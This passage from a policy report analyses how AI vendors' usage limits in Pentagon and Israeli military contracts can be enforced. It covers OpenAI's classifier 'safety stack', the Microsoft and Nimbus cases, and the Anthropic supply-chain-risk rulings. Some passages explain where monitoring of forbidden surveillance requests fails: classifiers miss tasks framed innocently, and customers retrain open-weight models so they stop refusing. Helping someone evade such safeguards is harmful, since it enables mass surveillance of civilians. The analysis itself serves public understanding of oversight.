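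Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the ban on domestic surveillance. Its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", might limit it to what the law already forbids. The office could also deny that it had "intentionally" watched Americans if it compiled files on them while looking for foreign agents. She suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or requiring special handling for them.

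OpenAI also reported a promise that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. The added clauses it published do not include this promise.

Tech Policy Press asked why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. Tillipman's convincing explanation is that Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if the government considered them lawful, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. The March wording on purchased data is the main exception.

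### Google and the other signatories

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company called it an amendment to its existing contract. The deal gives the Pentagon access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. In Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company's government work includes logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, but the deal covers "any lawful government purpose".

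The Information made the wording public, and The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify it. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main sentence, in which the parties agree that the system is "not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

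Drafters usually write "shall" for an obligation, as OpenAI's did in March. "Should" more often expresses an expectation, although a court might still find a duty because the parties "agree" to it. Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The final phrase is also a problem, because if it qualifies surveillance as well as weapons, Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans provided that a suitable person oversees it.

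Another sentence denies Google "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. On a narrow reading Google loses nothing, because a usage restriction is not a right to direct operations. But Hegseth had described Anthropic's restrictions as a veto, so the Pentagon's lawyers could use this sentence against Google if Google ever tried to enforce its own restrictions.

Google also seems to have made concessions on technical safeguards. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

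In May the Pentagon, using the name War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that all eight accepted the same clause, and little of the other six companies' wording is public.

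### One forbidden request in three places

Suppose the vendor's contract forbids mass domestic surveillance, and an analyst asks the vendor's model to match the records from the two million phones to names. The model might refuse wherever it runs. If it doesn't, what happens next depends on whose computers it runs on.

When a model runs on the vendor's own cloud, requests pass through the vendor's systems. A classifier, software that separates acceptable requests from suspect ones, could flag or block a request, and staff could suspend the account. OpenAI says it has kept similar powers in its classified work for the Pentagon. It says its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of classifiers and other controls that it operates and updates, with cleared employees "in the loop". OpenAI also complained that other AI labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage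 policies. It did not name any labs, but the court's findings about Claude Gov fit that description.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, it could stop the analyst within seconds, which Anthropic could not. But a classifier may not recognise the task, because code that finds where phones are overnight could also be used for a traffic survey. Tillipman could not tell from the published text which clause would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, though Hegseth's strategy calls for models free from vendors' constraints. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

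Trump's June memorandum adds another obstacle to enforcement, because a stricter classifier could count as a modification that needs prior approval. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment might specify who decides.

If the model runs on a partner's classified cloud, as Claude Gov does inside Palantir's platform, the monitor might give the request a high risk score that Anthropic would never see. Palantir or the Pentagon might notice. If Palantir has accepted Anthropic's usage policy, it has a duty to act, but the Pentagon is its paying customer. Anthropic would have to ask Palantir what had happened. When someone at Anthropic asked about Claude's part in the Maduro raid, Palantir told the Pentagon. Michael later cited Anthropic's questioning of that use as a reason to call the company hostile, which may discourage other vendors from asking.

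On a closed network, the Pentagon runs its own copy of the model on its own machines. If an analyst used it for a project that broke the vendor's limits, colleagues, a military lawyer or the inspector general might notice, but only the department could stop the project. The vendor could withhold its next model. This gives it some leverage, because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, but withholding one would take months to have an effect. If the model is open-weight, the Pentagon could also retrain it not to refuse requests.

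| Where the model runs | Who might notice | Who could stop the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own cloud | The vendor's classifiers and staff | The vendor, if its contract lets it |
| A partner's classified cloud | The partner and the Pentagon | The partner, if its contract lets it, or the Pentagon |
| The customer's closed network | The Pentagon's own staff | The Pentagon |

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

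Microsoft's action against an Israeli military intelligence unit in 2025 is the clearest case of a vendor enforcing its terms on an army. Conditions for enforcement were unusually favourable because the unit was using Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, with some of the storage in the Netherlands, and Israel's Ministry of Defense had accepted Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Even so, Microsoft opened this investigation only after The Guardian's report of 6 August about the recorded phone calls. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) stated that its terms banned such use and appointed the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

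The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain subscriptions. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

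Microsoft could act immediately once it learned of a violation, but it could not discover the violation itself. Its promise of privacy, which most customers have good reason to want, also protected the unit. A vendor that searched its customers' files would catch more violations, but few defence ministries would buy from it.

The effect on the surveillance itself is doubtful. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The ministry remained a customer for other services, including AI translation. Microsoft has since begun to strengthen its checks on national security contracts before signing them, and has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Both measures could help it learn of problems before the press reports them.

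### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to withdraw services, which Microsoft has used. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Project Nimbus, their 2021 cloud contract with Israel, bars both companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies. The Wire, reprinting an investigation by +972 Magazine, reported that the companies may not restrict Israel's use of the services even if it breaches their terms. The Intercept (2024) had earlier found that Nimbus runs under an "Adjusted Terms of Service", but could not establish how these differ from Google's usual terms.

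The leaked documents behind the +972 report also describe a secret signal. If a foreign authority forced Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbade the company to reveal it, the company would pay Israel a sum in shekels based on that country's dialling code. For the United States, whose code is +1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels. Google and Amazon denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. Google also says its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads, but The Intercept notes that Israel's finance ministry announced in 2021 that the deal would serve the "defense establishment".

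A November 2026 report suggests why such terms matter. Leaked documents indicate that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon for analysis with Rekognition, the company's facial recognition tool, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Amazon's cloud business replied that it could not see customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not show whether a match led to any particular arrest.

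Amazon's ignorance is much like Microsoft's before the Guardian's report. But if the Nimbus terms are as reported and cover this work, they would bar Amazon from responding as Microsoft did, even if it concluded that the military had broken the company's rules. A vendor may therefore be technically able to switch off a service but have no contractual right to do so.

### Audit, termination and suit

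An audit could give the vendor the knowledge it lacks, and auditing a classified system would require a contractual right to inspect, staff with security clearances, and access to the logs. OpenAI's cleared engineers may come close to meeting these conditions. But if one of them discovered a forbidden use, secrecy rules could stop the engineer from describing it to colleagues without clearance, possibly including the executives who would have to decide how to respond.

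A vendor's usual last resort is to terminate the contract, and OpenAI says it could do so if the Pentagon violated the terms. Tillipman objects that the misuse would already have happened by then. OpenAI has not published any notice periods, or any right the Pentagon may have to correct a breach before termination. On a closed network, the vendor would also have to trust the Pentagon to delete its copy of the model.

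The government might not let an important supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would use "government powers" to keep Claude until they had a replacement. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he demanded the company's help during a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it refused.

A vendor that sues faces a slow process designed for disputes about money. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers ordinary federal contracts, a contractor typically has to keep working while its claim proceeds, and usually receives money if it wins. Other transaction agreements fall outside that law, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. Money is a poor remedy for mass surveillance, because most of the harm falls on people who are not parties to the contract.

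Secrecy can prevent a vendor from enforcing its limits even if it has the right contract and knows about the breach. Under the state secrets privilege, the US government can withhold evidence from a court if disclosing it would endanger national security, and judges have dismissed some cases that could not proceed without it.

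## Whether a government may punish a vendor that refuses its terms

A vendor that doubts it could enforce its limits after delivery can refuse to sign, and the customer normally buys from another vendor. When Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause in February 2026, the Pentagon excluded it from military supply chains and told other companies to stop dealing with it. The two federal courts that have reviewed that response both accept that the Pentagon may choose its vendors but may not punish a company for its opinions. They disagree over whether the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for its terms or for its public statements.

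### From the ultimatum to the removal order

By February the two sides had spent months negotiating over Anthropic's last two usage restrictions. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and gave the account of the meeting in the court record. The government does not dispute it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not complain that it was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency.

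Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The act's best-known power lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Using that power probably would not have removed the restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules under the act ordinarily let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, though the department can override that exception. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has had to decide the question.

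Amodei had a point when he called the two threats contradictory. A government that expected sabotage from a supplier would hardly force it to keep serving military systems, though a government might well fear a supplier that is both indispensable and unreliable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

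Civilian agencies began to comply that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next week, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth's announcement, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated Monday 2 March, one business day later. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company received his notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

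The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. The California court dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, summarising the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell in early September.

### The two statutes

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code comes from the annual defence policy act for 2011. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to an article in Lawfare. The section lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier if there is a risk that an "adversary" will spy on or degrade a national security system by sabotaging it, building harmful functions into it or otherwise subverting it.

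The Secretary must consult procurement officials before determining in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain to committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require anyone to warn the supplier. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought this was presumably because Congress had foreign enemies in mind, who generally have no right to due process.

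An exclusion under section 3252 covers information technology that goes into national security systems, whether the supplier sells it directly or through a contractor. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally, and the section gives the Secretary no power over what other agencies buy.

Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader than the older statute. It lets the head of an agency bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier to do work for the agency. The risk can come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The D.C. Circuit explained that the agency head must make the same two written findings about necessity and milder measures.

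Section 4713 gives suppliers more protection in one respect, because the agency head must give them notice and a chance to respond before deciding. If he determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he may delay both, but must provide them as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. A supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places, and did so on 9 March.

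| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, other manipulation |
| Purchases covered | Information technology for national security systems | An agency's information technology more generally |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
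| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Officials had little experience using either power. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, his live account of a hearing in the California case, Parloff (2026) calls the section 3252 designation "unprecedented". Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes the 2018 act as rarely used.

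### The California ruling of 27 August

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. Her main conclusion was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech.

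To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. This timing is weaker evidence than the memorandum, because the penalties fell on 27 February, a deadline Hegseth had set before Amodei published anything about the meeting.

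The government replied that it would have acted identically if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin thought the government's other arguments undermined this claim. Government lawyers maintained that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the danger they described. The Pentagon had also worked under the usage restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. Lin inferred that officials might have settled quietly with Anthropic once they had made an example of it.

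A government has more freedom to act against its employees and contractors for what they say than against the general public, because it needs its own operations to run well. Lin held that the government could not rely on that freedom here, because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go beyond ending a contract, which any customer might do. She added that Anthropic would win even under the test more lenient to the government. At the July hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was "reticent" to answer yes or no.

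On due process, Lin found that Anthropic had suffered damage to its reputation and lost the right to compete for government work. Officials should have warned it first unless there was an emergency, and they had not shown one. She thought a warning would have made a difference, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a model once it was deployed. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions.

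Lin also held that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252. In her view, "adversary" and "subvert" refer to covert attacks, and a company does not become an enemy of the United States by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would do, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

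Lin found that Anthropic had not proved one of its constitutional claims, that Trump exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She still granted a permanent injunction against the penalties and refused to pause it for even a week. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and to use other vendors. Thayer objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that usage restrictions create for commanders.

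### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The three judges in Washington declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm", as PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported, but did not want to manage military procurement during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent.

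Katsas read "manipulate" to include changes made openly and with good intentions. On this reading, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function. The majority found past refusals and the dispute over the Maduro raid sufficient evidence of such a risk.

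This reading covers every large developer, because they all train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and so "manipulate" their products in Katsas's sense. The Pentagon may then exclude any of them if the Secretary finds that exclusion is necessary, and the majority did not examine that finding closely. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining in detail how each contractor used Claude. Lin had refused to accept a similar assertion without reasons.

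The majority's reasoning also leaves a gap, because the Pentagon objected to two restrictions in a contract, while the legal risk lay in Claude's training. Katsas connected the two through future versions of Claude. A company willing to lose a contract over a limit might train that limit into its next model, though the Pentagon would have a chance to detect it in its own tests.

Hegseth had claimed urgency to avoid giving Anthropic advance notice. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its April brief that the formal determination, dated 3 March, reached it on 19 March. Katsas decided that any mistake about urgency was harmless, because Anthropic had since seen the supporting material and replied to it, and Hegseth had rejected its reply on 3 June. He also held that due process allowed the Pentagon to hear the company after excluding it. Anthropic can reasonably object to this, since Hegseth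 had announced in February, before he weighed its reply, that his decision was "final".

Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his chronology. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay on the dangers of military AI. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Katsas considered Hegseth's angry language a poor guide to the law, and noted that most of the complaints in the post were about access to Claude.

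Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, without reaching the free speech question, because she concluded that section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. She argued that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit its meaning to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly attributes the opposite view to her, that Anthropic did fit the definition. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

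Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it had used "adversary" in the older statute, which supports Katsas's view that the supplier need not be an enemy. But it is less clear that "manipulate" covers a safeguard the supplier has disclosed to its customer.

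### Where the rulings conflict

Both results can stand because the statutes differ. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, and Lin had no power to review the section 4713 designation. Anthropic is therefore a supply chain risk under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott, while Katsas was judging only exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A rejected contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why the federal housing regulator had to stop as well. But Lin also held that the section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both courts traced his reasons largely to Michael's memorandum, so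 at least one of the courts is wrong about whether he was retaliating.

The evidence better supports Katsas on why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate the company unless it accepted the clause, his only condition, which suggests that the clause mattered to him. The evidence better supports Lin on the severity of the response, because officials wrote down their anger at Anthropic's public statements and went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. Most likely, the refusal led to the exclusion and the publicity made the penalties harsher. That would hurt the government's case under Lin's test, which requires it to prove that it would have imposed every penalty without the speech. Under the test as Katsas stated it, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

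The courts also disagree about urgency. The government gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it could not spend a week or two hearing Anthropic first. The government could answer that replacing installed software takes months, while new contracts can stop at once. Lin relied on a ruling that a D.C. Circuit panel had issued nine days before hers, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai. As she read it, the government must warn a company before labelling it a security risk unless it can show a specific need for haste, and a general appeal to national security is not enough.

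Much of this litigation was avoidable. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's agreement lapse, declined to order more, or asked prime contractors to use another model. Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Lawfare article argues that ordinary powers were enough to drop the vendor. The government told Lin that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She found no sign of that concern in Michael's memorandum, and pointed out that the normal rules for barring a contractor already restrict subcontracts. Those rules also give the company notice and a hearing.

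### What contractors had to do

Other defence companies had to work out which of these orders applied to them. A contractor might sell the Air Force maintenance software with Claude built in, use Claude to write code and run a help desk for the Department of Agriculture, and give its accountants Claude subscriptions.

Hegseth's post of 27 February forbade all four uses. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* said at the time that Hegseth seemed to regard the decision as final, although there was no sign the Pentagon had put it into effect.

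In March, Justice Department lawyers made three concessions about the section 3252 designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific Pentagon project. Contractors could use Claude for other federal work and for commercial work. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon used another power to forbid it.

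Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended that designation and Trump's order. PBS reported that the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for federal employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The section 4713 designation remained, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on 8 April. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) said that this decision appeared to conflict with Lin's. In practice, a contractor could offer Claude to the Department of Agriculture but not to the Air Force.

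| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post, 27 February | Section 3252, after the concessions | Section 4713, still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into software for the Pentagon | Forbidden | Forbidden in national security systems | Forbidden |
| Writing code for Pentagon software | Forbidden | Allowed unless the Pentagon objects | Unsettled |
| Work for other agencies | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
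| The contractor's own business | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The last column follows the wording of section 4713, because the concessions that Wiley lists concerned the other designation. Writing code is the difficult case, because the statute lets the Pentagon bar subcontracts that use Anthropic to do the Pentagon's work, and an ordinary software subscription is not obviously one of those. But the chief information officer ordered that the ban be included in every defence contract, and the majority did not require Hegseth to distinguish between uses. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law does not seem to require that, but a company that depends on the Pentagon may prefer to stop using them rather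 than argue over one clause.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that it did so after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued before Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions and Lin's judgment. The ruling does conflict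 with Lin's judgment on free speech and due process, but only weakly on the statute, because she was interpreting a different one.

Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and the Catholic scholars who had backed Anthropic earlier, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

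Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges had not announced whether they would rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November. If they agree to, they will normally set aside the panel's judgment. The designation would probably stay in force meanwhile, because the court has already refused to suspend it.

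In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from her August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court accepts her view of the First Amendment and the D.C. Circuit keeps to Katsas's, only the Supreme Court can resolve the conflict.

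## Whether one company's refusal changes what armed forces do

The Pentagon replaced Claude without waiting for the courts. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on 11 October 2026 that the model had "already been replaced" and that the switch had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). People who call refusal pointless predict roughly this outcome, with another supplier stepping in and the army carrying on. Whether that excuses the second supplier is a moral question, but Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 provide some evidence on how soon an army finds a substitute and how good the substitute is.

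### Project Maven after Google

Project Maven used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied the project through ECS Federal, a contractor that resold Google's services and says it has served Maven since 2017. ECS, the main contractor, therefore stayed when Google left and only had to replace Google on its team.

Microsoft started work under ECS in 2019, for $30 million, and Amazon in 2020, for $20 million, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who founded the monitoring group Tech Inquiry, found the subcontracts. These subcontracts do not mention Maven, but Poulson linked them to it because others under the same ECS deals do. That is a reasonable inference but not proof.

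Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion* cites the inspector general's count of Project Maven awards between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts to ECS, one to MORSE and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. One of the ECS contracts, code-named Kubera, has a number from the 2018 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, so the Pentagon must have signed it that September, five months after a leaked memo revealed the turmoil inside Google. According to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*, the memo concerned Google's decision to provide TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. TensorFlow is open source, so Google could not have withdrawn it.

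It is hard to say whether Google's exit slowed Maven, partly because the Pentagon deleted the records of roughly $200 million in Maven-related contracts, citing national security exceptions, as Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. The programme did survive. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it, and in March 2026 the Pentagon reportedly made that system a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

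The refusal had a clearer effect on Google, which promised in 2018 not to pursue AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. Sankar now lists Google's models among those the Pentagon uses in place of Claude.

### Signing the substitutes

In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Officials were already looking for alternatives. Before the ban, xAI agreed to "all lawful use" and signed a deal for classified work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published on 23 February. The Pentagon also sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI.

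| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Axios reports xAI's classified agreement | 4 days before |
| 27 February | OpenAI signs | 0 |
| 27 April | Google signs | 59 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces eight companies | 63 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent of the work has moved | 195 |
| 11 October | Sankar says Claude has been replaced | 226 |

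The Pentagon thus had two other suppliers under contract on the day it broke with Anthropic, but putting their models to work took much longer. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the 1 May announcement did not say when the models would be available.

### Removing Claude

On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Part of the difficulty was that the Maven Smart System relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, as Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters. A prompt written for one model often works less well with another. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict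 Claude?* adds that staff have to remove each integration separately, get security approval for whatever replaces it, and learn what mistakes the new model tends to make.

The deadline also moved. Six months from Hegseth's announcement was 27 August, and the chief information officer's first memo, in early March, set a deadline of 2 September. Breaking Defense obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). The second memo is almost identical to the first but no longer describes Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier, which probably explains the new memo, though the Pentagon gave no reason.

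The order then spread slowly. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period, although some had heard earlier. Contractors had to report every Anthropic product in their systems, which is difficult when a supplier's supplier may have used Claude without telling anyone.

The Pentagon did not finish removing Claude within 180 days of the first memo. On 10 September, eight days after that deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, so the Pentagon did not have to stop the removal. Sankar's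 statement suggests that the Pentagon met the second deadline or missed it by days. He is well placed to know about Palantir's platform but less so about other contractors' products, and his company profits from customers' ability to switch models.

The evidence on whether rival models are as good as Claude is mixed. In February officials thought Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. By September Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible because models improve quickly. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official also complained of being unable to build agents on the Pentagon's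 GenAI.mil portal or use it inside an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

### The model the government still wanted

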